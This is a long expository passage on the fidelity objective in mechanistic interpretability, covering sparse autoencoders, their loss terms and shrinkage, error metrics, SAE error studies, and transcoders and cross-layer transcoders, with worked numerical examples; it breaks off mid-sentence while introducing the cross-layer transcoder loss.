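# Matching a Frozen Model: The Fidelity Objective in Decomposing Neural Networks into Interpretable Parts

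## What is matched, and why the original model is held fixed

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms a person can follow and check. This is difficult because nobody wrote the network's algorithm. Training adjusted millions or billions of numbers until the outputs were good, and the resulting algorithm is spread across those numbers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work of recovering it into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. The last two steps depend on doing the first well. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that even perfect descriptions of badly chosen parts will not add up to an explanation of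 the whole.

Researchers now mostly do the splitting by training as well. They set up a collection of parts with adjustable numbers and tune those numbers until the parts together reproduce what the network does. The network being explained is the *target model*, the collection of parts is the *decomposition*, and how closely the decomposition reproduces the target model, on some stated measure, is its *fidelity*. Two calculations can agree on every answer and still reach those answers differently, so even perfect fidelity does not guarantee *mechanistic faithfulness*, which requires the decomposition to also compute its result the way the target model does.

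### From text to next-token probabilities

The target is usually a transformer language model. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description that most later work relies on. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running sum is the *residual stream*, and at any depth it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

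Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers carry information between positions, while MLP layers work on one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the layer's neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

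Training sets a model's *weights*, the entries of its matrices, and they are the same for every input. *Activations* are the intermediate results, which change with every input. The small four-layer model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has about 67 million weights, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer and 50,277 logits at every position.

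### Why neurons are poor units

A network is already divided into neurons, and describing it neuron by neuron would be exact but close to unreadable. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A part that responds to several unrelated concepts is called *polysemantic*. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads are polysemantic too, and whole layers look too coarse to serve as the parts.

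The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is Korean") than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so switching on one feature looks like switching on each neighbour at 31% strength. This interference does little harm when features rarely occur together.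 The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so high-dimensional spaces have room for far more features. Whether large language models work this way is still a hypothesis. If they do, their parts should be directions that outnumber the dimensions, with only a few active on any one input.

### Distance plus complexity

Most methods for finding such parts train them on a loss, a number that training makes as small as it can, of the following general shape:

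total loss = distance(target model, reconstruction) + λ × complexity of the parts used

The researcher picks the weight λ, which sets how much error to accept for a simpler explanation. Gauderis and colleagues derive the two terms, complexity and distance, from the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that lets you describe the data in full with the fewest bits. Complexity is then the length of the explanation, and distance is the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's real behaviour from it. They prefer to fix a tolerable distance and look for the simplest explanation within it, rather than add the two terms. Researchers more commonly keep the sum, train several decompositions at different values of λ, and plot the trade-off.

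The standard *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is the plainest instance. It takes one activation vector x from the target model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In simplified notation, the version that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) use as their baseline in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* has an encoder and a decoder:

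f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The encoder multiplies the vector by a learned matrix E, adds a learned offset c, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f belongs to one *latent*, an element of the dictionary: f₁ says how active the first latent is on this input, and d₁ is the direction it contributes. (Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the line between what the SAE has learned and what the network represents.) The decoder adds up the active directions and a constant vector b to give the reconstruction x̂. There are many more latents than dimensions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, start with 46,080 of them for the 768 dimensions of GPT2-small, an early OpenAI language model. The loss is

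L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where the first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activation values. Every direction must have length one. Otherwise training could shrink all the activation values, lengthen the directions to compensate, and lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

The two terms can favor different explanations of the same activation, and the researcher's choice of λ determines which one has the lower total. For example, if x = (3.1, 4.0), b is zero, and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), then activating the first two at 3.1 and 4.0 reproduces x exactly, with a penalty of 7.1λ. Activating only the third, at 5, gives (3, 4), which has a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 5λ. At λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.71 for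 the two latents and 0.51 for the single latent, so the single latent has the lower total despite its error. At λ = 0.001, the totals are 0.0071 and 0.015, so the exact reconstruction has the lower total.

### Four measures

*Mean squared error* (MSE) is the squared distance averaged over inputs. The single latent above gave a squared distance of 0.01. If the reconstruction of a second input misses by 0.3 in one coordinate and 0.4 in the other, its squared distance is 0.25, and the MSE over the two inputs is 0.13. Some authors also divide by the number of coordinates, so raw values from different papers may not be comparable.

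*L0* is the number of active parts, averaged over input positions. If 60, 70 and 80 latents are active at three positions, L0 is 70, regardless of how strongly each one is active. Researchers want to keep L0 itself small, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that it is not differentiable. The count changes in jumps, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. Training uses the L1 penalty as a substitute, which has side effects such as systematically underestimating how active each latent is.

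The other two measures are based on how the target model's next-token probabilities change when researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model. *KL divergence* compares the two sets of probabilities directly. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the original probability times the logarithm of the original probability divided by the new one. Suppose the target model gives "Paris" 0.8 and "London" 0.2, and the reconstruction changes this to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping their roles gives a slightly different value (about 0.10 here).

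*Cross-entropy (CE) increase* also depends on which token actually came next in the text. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to that token, so lower is better. If the next word was "Paris", the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51, an increase of 0.29. If it was "London", the loss falls by 0.69, and the damaged model looks better than the original. Averaging the two cases with the target model's own probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, gives the KL divergence of 0.09. On real text the two measures can differ. A reconstruction can change many predictions and show no CE increase if the changes help as much as they hurt, but each change would still add to the KL divergence.

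One standard SAE that Braun and colleagues trained on layer 6 of GPT2-small had an average of 69.4 latents active per token (its L0), out of roughly 26,000 still in use. Inserting its reconstructions into the model raised cross-entropy by 0.145, from 3.139 to about 3.28. This lowered the geometric mean probability the model assigned to the correct next token from about 4.3% to 3.7%.

### Why the target model may not move

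This training changes only the decomposition's parameters. The target model's weights stay fixed because the decomposition has to explain that particular model. If both could change, training could reduce the distance between them either by improving the decomposition or by changing the model to fit it. In the extreme case, the model's activations would all go to zero, and a decomposition with no parts would match them perfectly. A smaller change to the model would be harder to notice and just as bad, because the finished decomposition would explain a different network from the original.

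Gauderis and colleagues compare this to optimising a program. A programmer can rewrite code to make it faster as long as it still computes the same thing. Similarly, researchers keep the model's behaviour constant and vary its decomposition to make it easier to understand. A frozen network is also an unusually convenient target because anyone with the weights can run it on any input and see exactly what it does, without the noise of ordinary data. Gradients can still pass through a frozen model. Braun and colleagues, for example, run the frozen later layers on the SAE's output and send gradients back through them, but update only the SAE.

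Other methods train the model itself to be interpretable. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) insert sparse bottlenecks into a pretrained model and finetune the whole model. One of their small models had a loss of 1.66 after finetuning, compared with 1.82 for the pretrained original, so it was no longer the same predictor. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train new transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The circuits for simple tasks are about 16 times smaller than in a dense model of similar loss, but they think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability.

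Freezing the model may well reduce performance. In preliminary tests, Tamkin and colleagues kept the language model fixed, trained only the codebooks to reconstruct its activations, and got significantly worse results. But they had also dropped the language-modelling loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing. Explaining an existing model still calls for a fixed reference. To explain an already trained dense model, Gao and colleagues link it to a sparse model with learned translations between the two sets of activations. They train the sparse model so that runs passing partly through each model produce outputs close, in KL divergence, to those of the original dense model.

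### Why neither term works alone

Without the complexity term, the best decomposition is the whole target model as a single part, which has perfect fidelity but explains nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their own method would allow this if the parts did not have to be simple. SAEs have a less obvious version of this problem. An SAE with 1,536 latents for a 768-dimensional activation can reproduce every vector exactly by using one latent for the positive side of each coordinate and one for the negative side. These latents are no easier to interpret than the original coordinates.

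Without the distance term, an empty decomposition would score best on the objective. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) places the mechanisms of a network between two extremes, the network's full set of weights and a set of zeros, which does nothing. An SAE reaches the second extreme when its sparsity coefficient λ is large enough. Every latent then stays off, so L0 is zero and the reconstruction is the same constant vector b for every input.

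A useless decomposition can still satisfy both terms if complexity counts only the parts active at one time. Braun and colleagues note in their 2024 SAE work that a sufficiently large dictionary could hold a separate entry for every datapoint. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table, with an L0 of 1 and no error on the data it came from.

There are four main choices for what the distance compares. An SAE matches an activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, objects that this mainly accounts for what the network represents at one point and leaves out how later layers transform it. A *transcoder*, a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, targets the transformation instead. *End-to-end training* matches the model's final predictions rather than intermediate vectors. Parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into many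 small matrices called subcomponents, also matches the final predictions, but requires the match to hold under *ablation*, the partial or complete removal of subcomponents that are supposedly not needed for the current input.

| What is matched | What the distance compares | Usual distance | Method | What a perfect match leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An activation | A vector inside the model and its reconstruction from that same vector | Squared error | Standard SAE | Whether later layers use what the SAE has found |
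| A layer's output | The layer's real output and a prediction of it from the layer's input | Squared error | Transcoder | Whether the layer computes its output in the same way |
| The final output | Next-token probabilities with and without the reconstruction inserted | KL divergence | End-to-end SAE | Whether the later layers reach the prediction by the same route |
| The final output under ablation | Next-token probabilities of the intact model and of the model with supposedly unneeded subcomponents scaled down | KL divergence | Parameter decomposition | Whether the match survives ablations that nobody tried |

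## Matching activations at one point with squared error

Standard SAE training is local. The loss only compares an activation with its reconstruction, so how later layers use that activation doesn't affect what the SAE learns. This means training takes little compute, but it also causes most of the method's problems.

### One training step

The SAEs that Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trains on GPT2-small are typical of current practice. The procedure goes like this:

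1. Run the frozen model on ordinary web text and save the residual stream after block 8 (a block is an attention layer followed by an MLP layer). Each token gives one vector of 768 numbers, and a full run uses 100 million tokens.
2. Normalise. Subtract the average vector from every activation, then divide them all by one constant, their typical size.
3. Encode each vector into 16,384 latents and keep about 32 of them, setting the rest to zero.
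4. Decode the active latents into a reconstruction.
5. Take the squared error, averaged over a batch, and add a sparsity penalty if the SAE has one. Adjust the SAE along the gradient, then reset every decoder direction to length one.

The constant in step 2 is the same for every token, so dividing by it only changes the units. An activation ten times longer than usual is still ten times longer after the division, and a 5% error on it adds a hundred times as much to the squared error as a 5% error on an ordinary activation.

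Once the activations are on disk, training no longer requires the language model. Deshpande's plain squared-error SAE processes about 315,000 activations per second on a single GPU.

### Normalised error, variance explained and cosine similarity

Researchers rarely report the raw squared error, because its size depends on the units. They use one of three rescaled versions, with sums running over all tokens and x̄ standing for the average activation:

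normalised MSE = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x‖²

fraction of variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

cosine similarity = (x · x̂) / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

The first two differ only in the denominator, but this can matter a great deal. Suppose an SAE outputs (10, 0) for both of the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1). Its normalised MSE is 2/202, or about 0.01, and its cosine similarity is 0.995, both of which look excellent. But its variance explained is zero, because (10, 0) is the average of the two activations and loses everything that distinguishes them.

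Variance explained is therefore the less misleading score here, but it is biased towards directions in which activations vary a lot. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this bias can be severe. Many language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates on certain tokens, so a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), can account for almost all of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, it accounts for 99.9%. Their SAE for that model explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

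If PC1 holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then the unexplained fraction outside PC1 is the reported unexplained fraction multiplied by 1/(1 − w). That factor is about 890 for Qwen and a little over 3 for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model in which PC1 holds 70% of the variance. So the same reported score can correspond to quite different reconstruction quality outside PC1 in two models.

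Cosine similarity ignores length. If the activation is (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (6, 8), the cosine similarity is a perfect 1, but the squared error is 25. Ignoring length is partly justified because most recent transformers divide the residual stream by its own length before each attention or MLP layer uses it, as Naihin and Stambler (2026) point out in *Size Doesn't Matter*. When they swapped the directions of two tokens' activations, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much (in KL divergence) as when they swapped the lengths. Length still has some effect because later layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Doubling the reconstruction's length would halve the relative weight of everything added afterwards.

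A standard encoder scores each latent by the inner product of its encoder direction with the activation x. This score grows with the activation's length, so long activations switch on latents that fit them poorly. Naihin and Stambler replaced it with ‖x‖ᵃ times the cosine between the encoder direction and x, where a = 1 recovers the standard score and a = 0 removes the effect of length. The exponent a is learned during training, and it settled near 0.26. Fixing a at 0 made training collapse, because they kept squared error as the loss and the decoder still had to reproduce the activation's full length.

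The old and new SAEs all explained about 77% of the variance, but their dictionaries differed. A classifier that used only the best single latent to detect a labelled concept was 67% accurate with the standard SAE and 81% accurate with the new ones. Naihin and Stambler also report that on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times too long, with a variance explained of −184 (below zero means that the average activation would have been a better guess). This is hard to reconcile with 77% overall, since a plain average that included such a quarter would be far below zero. The −184 is better taken as a sign that the SAE reconstructs long activations badly than as a measure of how badly. A second, independently trained SAE had the same problem.

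### Shrinkage and its fixes

The original SAEs had a more basic defect, which comes from adding an L1 penalty to the squared error. Take one latent whose direction is exactly right. Let x be the activation value it should have and a the value that the SAE gives it. The loss is

(x − a)² + λa

The slope of the loss with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ/2. With x = 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a = 0.9, where it is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, compared with 0.20 at the correct value of 1. Training therefore moves away from a perfect reconstruction to reduce the penalty slightly, but sparsity doesn't improve because the latent is still active.

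The shortfall is λ/2 whatever the size of x, so weak latents lose the largest share of their value. At the same λ, a latent that should be at 5 loses 2% of its value, one that should be at 0.2 loses half, and anything at 0.1 or below becomes zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured this *shrinkage* in trained SAEs and found that it got worse as λ increased. Scaling the values back up afterwards doesn't fully correct the problem, because the penalty can also distort the directions the SAE learns.

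Three designs from 2024 avoid the problem. In a *gated* SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, the encoder computes a gate score for each latent, which determines whether the latent is on, and a separate magnitude, which sets how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate scores. It may shrink them, but they affect the reconstruction only through whether each one is above zero. This on-off step gives no gradient, so an extra loss term trains the gate to pick out useful latents by measuring how well a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the activation from the gate scores themselves.

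A *JumpReLU* SAE has one encoder and a learned threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it stay the same. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, 0.2 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. The penalty counts the active latents, so lowering a latent from 1 to 0.9 doesn't reduce it. Because this count doesn't provide a useful gradient, training uses an approximate one near the threshold. A *TopK* SAE keeps the k largest latents, sets the others to zero and has no sparsity penalty. Deshpande and Naihin and Stambler both use a variant, BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a whole batch so that some tokens can have more active latents than others.

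The fixes mostly worked. Gated SAEs had essentially no shrinkage by Rajamanoharan and colleagues' measure, and needed about half as many active latents for similar fidelity. But Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, were still about 10% shorter than the originals. Some of this shrinkage may be unavoidable, because a reconstruction that leaves out part of the original tends to be shorter even without a penalty. For example, dropping the second number from (4, 3) reduces the vector's length from 5 to 4.

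Removing the pressure on activation values also had a drawback, which became clear only later. Suppose the SAE must reproduce the vector (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) can do this with an activation of 10. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also do it with activations of 8.33 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Squared error is zero in both cases, and TopK allows either solution as long as its limit on active latents leaves room for both. The L1 penalty is lower for the single latent, because its activation is 10 while the activations of the pair sum to 16.7.

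Delisle and Tan found that this happens on a large scale along PC1. They trained SAEs from different random starts, ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rises when one of them is set to zero, and checked whether the 50 most important latents in one run had a close match in another. The GPT2-small results were:

| SAE type | When a latent is on | What the penalty acts on | Top-50 latents found again in another run |
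|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Its value is above zero | All activation values | 100% |
| Gated | Its gate score is above zero | Gate scores | 11% |
| JumpReLU | Its value is above a learned threshold | The number of active latents | 11.5% |
| TopK | Its value is among the k largest | Nothing | 5.5% |

The gated SAEs did much better on some other models, such as Pythia-1.4B (86%), while TopK stayed at 10% or below on most models with a dominant PC1. In a separate GPT2-small experiment, adding a size penalty to TopK raised the figure from 6% to 95% with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. So two SAEs with nearly the same error can differ greatly in which latents matter most, and the penalty that causes shrinkage also affects which of them training produces.

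### Squared error and what later layers use

Even without shrinkage, squared error penalizes a given amount of error equally in every direction, although errors in some directions affect the model's output more than others. Suppose the activation is (10, 1) and the later layers use only the second number. The reconstruction (8, 1) leaves the model's output unchanged but has a squared error of 4. Training on squared error favors the reconstruction (10, 0), which has a squared error of only 1, even though it erases the number the later layers use.

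Cosine similarity ranks the second higher (0.9997 against 0.995), but only by luck. If the later layers used only the first number, (10, 0) would be the harmless reconstruction and its cosine would still be lower. Comparing the two vectors alone cannot determine whether a reconstruction is harmless, because that depends on the rest of the network. End-to-end SAEs address this by training on the model's final predictions instead.

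Deshpande takes a different approach but still matches activations at one point. The work starts from a proof that squared error and sparsity together do not determine which information survives. Deshpande tests what survives by fitting a *readout*, a linear formula that predicts a target from the activations. The fit uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to ordinary least squares.

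The proof (Proposition 1) needs only two activations and two latents. The activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A gives (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and reconstruction B gives (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one latent per activation and have a total squared error of 0.25. A separate readout is fitted to the original activations and to each reconstruction, with a target of 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. At the penalty strength in Deshpande's illustration, the readout from the original activations predicts 0.5 on the first input, because the penalty shrinks the weights. The readout from B also predicts 0.5, but the one from A predicts 0.69. If the target is instead 1 only on the second input, A matches the original and B is off by the same amount. Neither reconstruction is better overall, and they can't be distinguished by measuring error or L0.

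The difference in this example depends entirely on the ridge penalty, and a readout without one would fit both reconstructions perfectly. The size of the effect has to be measured on real SAEs.

The remedy is an extra term in the loss. During training, Deshpande draws random targets, fits one ridge readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, and penalises the difference between their predictions:

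loss = α × normalised MSE + γ × readout disagreement + sparsity term

The objective has to keep squared error. If an SAE rotated every activation in the same way, newly fitted readouts would adapt and make the same predictions, but the frozen later layers would receive meaningless inputs.

In three pairs of SAEs trained on GPT2-small that differed only in this term, the disagreement on held-out activations fell by 10.6 to 11.4%. Squared error also fell slightly, by 0.06 to 0.31%, but each training step took about 21% longer. Of the random targets, 67 to 69% were noticeably better preserved and 9 to 10% were noticeably worse.

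Deshpande also tested the reconstructions on the model's later layers, whose weights are fixed, unlike those of a newly fitted readout. With the new SAE's reconstructions in place, the KL divergence from the original predictions on web text was 1 to 3% lower than with the plain SAE's, but accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task where the model chooses which of two names correctly finishes a sentence. In one pair of SAEs for another small model, Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to five latents also detected labelled concepts slightly less well with the new SAE. The result shows that squared error leaves freedom that a better loss can use, but not that this loss uses it in the way the model would need. The main evidence comes from one layer of one small model.

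### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

The (10, 1) problem would be mild in practice if SAE errors pointed in random directions, because a random direction in a 768-dimensional space usually overlaps little with the directions the later layers use. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested whether the errors point in random directions, using early SAEs for GPT2-small that still had the L1 penalty.

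For each token, Gurnee picked a random point at the same distance from the true activation as the SAE reconstruction, then inserted each into the frozen model and measured how much it changed the next-token probabilities. The two have the same squared error, so any difference in their effects must come from the direction of the error. Over 2 million tokens, SAE reconstructions in the residual stream caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

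Shrinkage doesn't explain why SAE errors do more harm than random ones. When Gurnee kept each activation's true direction but gave it the reconstruction's length, the predictions barely changed. SAE errors were also more than twice as harmful as random ones when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, so the difference can't come only from errors that point the same way across many tokens and add up. The effect varied a lot between tokens, with many reconstructions no worse than a typical random point and many others far worse. It didn't correlate with token frequency, so rare words don't explain it either.

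Gurnee read this as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors, and that lowering squared error further might not make them more faithful. The post also offered a more mundane explanation, that random points are an unfair comparison. If activations occupy only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model ignores the rest, half of a random error's squared length falls in dimensions that don't affect the model. One reader argued in the comments that the result might even count in the SAEs' favour. If the latents are the directions the model uses, even small errors in their values will fall along those directions and do damage. Gurnee replied that the damage should then be consistently high, and it wasn't. Another reader partially replicated the experiment on the first two layers of GPT2-small and Pythia-70M, and found one place where random perturbations did more damage than the SAE.

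Later work in 2024 mostly supported the boring explanation. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, proposed that a real activation sits on a plateau, where small perturbations should hardly affect the output, and that perturbations in some directions leave the plateau sooner than others. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found further evidence that GPT-2 is more sensitive to a perturbation towards another real activation than to a random one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with an improved baseline. According to Engels and colleagues, the new baseline perturbations pointed along the difference between two real activations. Compared with these perturbations, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually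 harmful.

So the factor of 2 to 4.5 is real, but it reflects how harmless random noise is as much as it reflects the SAEs. SAE errors are still a practical concern because they lie in directions that affect the output, so a squared error small enough to be harmless as noise can be harmful as a reconstruction error. Giglemiani and colleagues also built artificial activations by combining latents in statistically realistic ways, and found no plateaus around them. A list of active latents therefore doesn't seem to capture everything that makes GPT-2 robust near its own activations.

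### The predictable part of the error

Engels and colleagues studied what an SAE's error consists of, using the newer JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They call the variance that an SAE fails to explain its "dark matter". If an SAE missed only patternless noise, its error would be unpredictable. To test this, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error on 150,000 tokens and evaluated it on another 97,000.

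The errors were surprisingly predictable. For most of the SAEs, a linear formula explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's size. For the error vector itself, which includes direction, the figure ranged from 15 to 72% and was typically about half. Leftover shrinkage doesn't explain this, because it would make the predicted error point almost exactly along the activation (a cosine near 1), and the actual cosine was around 0.5. The result suggests that the SAEs mostly fail to learn whole subspaces of the activation.

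The unpredictable remainder, called *nonlinear error*, is the more worrying part. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at fixed L0. Bigger SAEs reduced only the predictable part, and they did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. If this trend continues, scaling up will never remove the nonlinear error. However, this is an extrapolation from one collection of SAEs, and the pattern was less clear in other layers.

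Several checks suggest that the two parts differ in kind, though the gaps are not large. Engels and colleagues trained a fresh SAE on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. However, each part contributes to the rise in cross-entropy roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part isn't just noise with no effect on the model's predictions.

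The nonlinear error is also hard to remove. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more careful search, without changing the dictionary, cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the network predicted between 4 and 14% of the nonlinear error.

Newer SAEs have reduced the total error but not eliminated it. In Delisle and Tan's 2026 experiments, TopK SAEs with 64 active latents still left 12 to 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. To reduce this error, they subtract PC1 from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards, so the SAE doesn't have to use latents to represent it. This lowered the remaining error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 is most dominant, and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested.

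## Matching what a layer computes: transcoders and replacement models

An SAE reconstructs a vector, so even a perfect one wouldn't show how the model produced that vector. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer.

Suppose a tiny layer has two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and outputs ReLU(p + q − 1). The output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. An SAE trained on the output can reproduce it with one latent that turns on when the output is 1, and nothing in that SAE involves p or q. A transcoder can also use one latent, but that latent's encoder has to add the two inputs and subtract 1, so a researcher can see from its weights that the output requires both inputs.

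### The transcoder loss

Others had proposed the idea before, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to explore it in detail. Their transcoder has the same architecture as a standard SAE. With x as the MLP layer's input, it computes

z = ReLU(Ex + c)

T(x) = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

and its loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

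The transcoder loss differs from the SAE loss only in the target of the first term, which is the layer's real output instead of x. A transcoder can't reach zero error by copying each coordinate of x, as a large SAE can, because the layer's output differs from its input.

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to trace how parts in different layers affect each other. This is awkward with SAEs because thousands of nonlinear neurons lie between an SAE latent before an MLP layer and one after it, so the earlier latent's effect on the later one changes with the rest of the input. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the MLP layer. An earlier transcoder latent's direct contribution to a later one is its activation times the dot product of its output direction with the later latent's encoder direction. If the activation is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier latent adds 1.5 to the later one's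 input. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

They trained transcoders and SAEs at several levels of sparsity on one MLP layer each of GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They then inserted the outputs into the frozen model and measured cross-entropy on 3.2 million tokens. At a given L0, the transcoders did at least as well as the SAEs in all three models. The transcoders had the harder task, because only the SAEs take as input the vector they have to reproduce. However, the learning rate used for both was tuned on transcoders, which may have hurt the SAEs' performance. In a blind test on 50 random latents of each kind, they judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable, a gap too small to favour either method.

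Later comparisons of transcoders and SAEs have had mixed results. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the Gemma Scope release found transcoders strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained both on the same model and data and found the transcoder latents significantly more interpretable. The results are compatible because the first concerns fidelity at a given sparsity and the second concerns what the latents respond to.

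Paulo and colleagues also introduced the *skip transcoder*, which adds a learned matrix S that acts directly on the input:

T(x) = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + Sx

The loss is still the squared distance to the layer's real output. The matrix S can model the roughly linear part of the layer's behaviour, leaving the latents to model the rest. This lowered the reconstruction error without making the latents less interpretable. However, L0 doesn't count S, even though S is active on every input and nobody has split it into parts. At equal L0, a skip transcoder therefore has an uninterpreted component that an ordinary transcoder lacks.

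A transcoder with good average fidelity can also contain a latent that hurts performance on a particular task. Dunefsky and colleagues gave GPT2-small 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should favour years after 37. They replaced one MLP layer with its transcoder and kept only the latents whose activations varied most across the prompts. With fewer than 24 latents, the transcoder did better on the task than the original layer did with the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th latent sharply reduced performance because it raised the scores of all the year tokens about equally. Even without that latent, the transcoder did worse than the full original layer.

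### Sharing latents across layers

If researchers train a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept tends to reappear across layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with per-layer transcoders and found a path of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next.

A *crosscoder* avoids such repetition by using one dictionary for several layers. Each latent has a single activation value, which the encoder computes from all the layers together, and a separate output direction for each layer. The loss adds up the SAE error over the n layers:

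L = ‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² + sparsity penalty

Here xₗ is the activation at layer l, and the penalty usually weights each latent's activation by the lengths of its output directions. One latent can then represent "Copenhagen" at every layer where it occurs. But a crosscoder still copies activations, and its encoder may use activations from late layers to reconstruct those from early ones. It can't replace the model's layers, because it needs their outputs as input.

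A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) keeps the shared latents and restores the order of computation. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If aₗ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer l, the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output yₗ is

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

where the matrix D₁ₗ holds the directions that the latents of layer 1 write to layer l, and so on. The loss that Ameisen and colleagues use is

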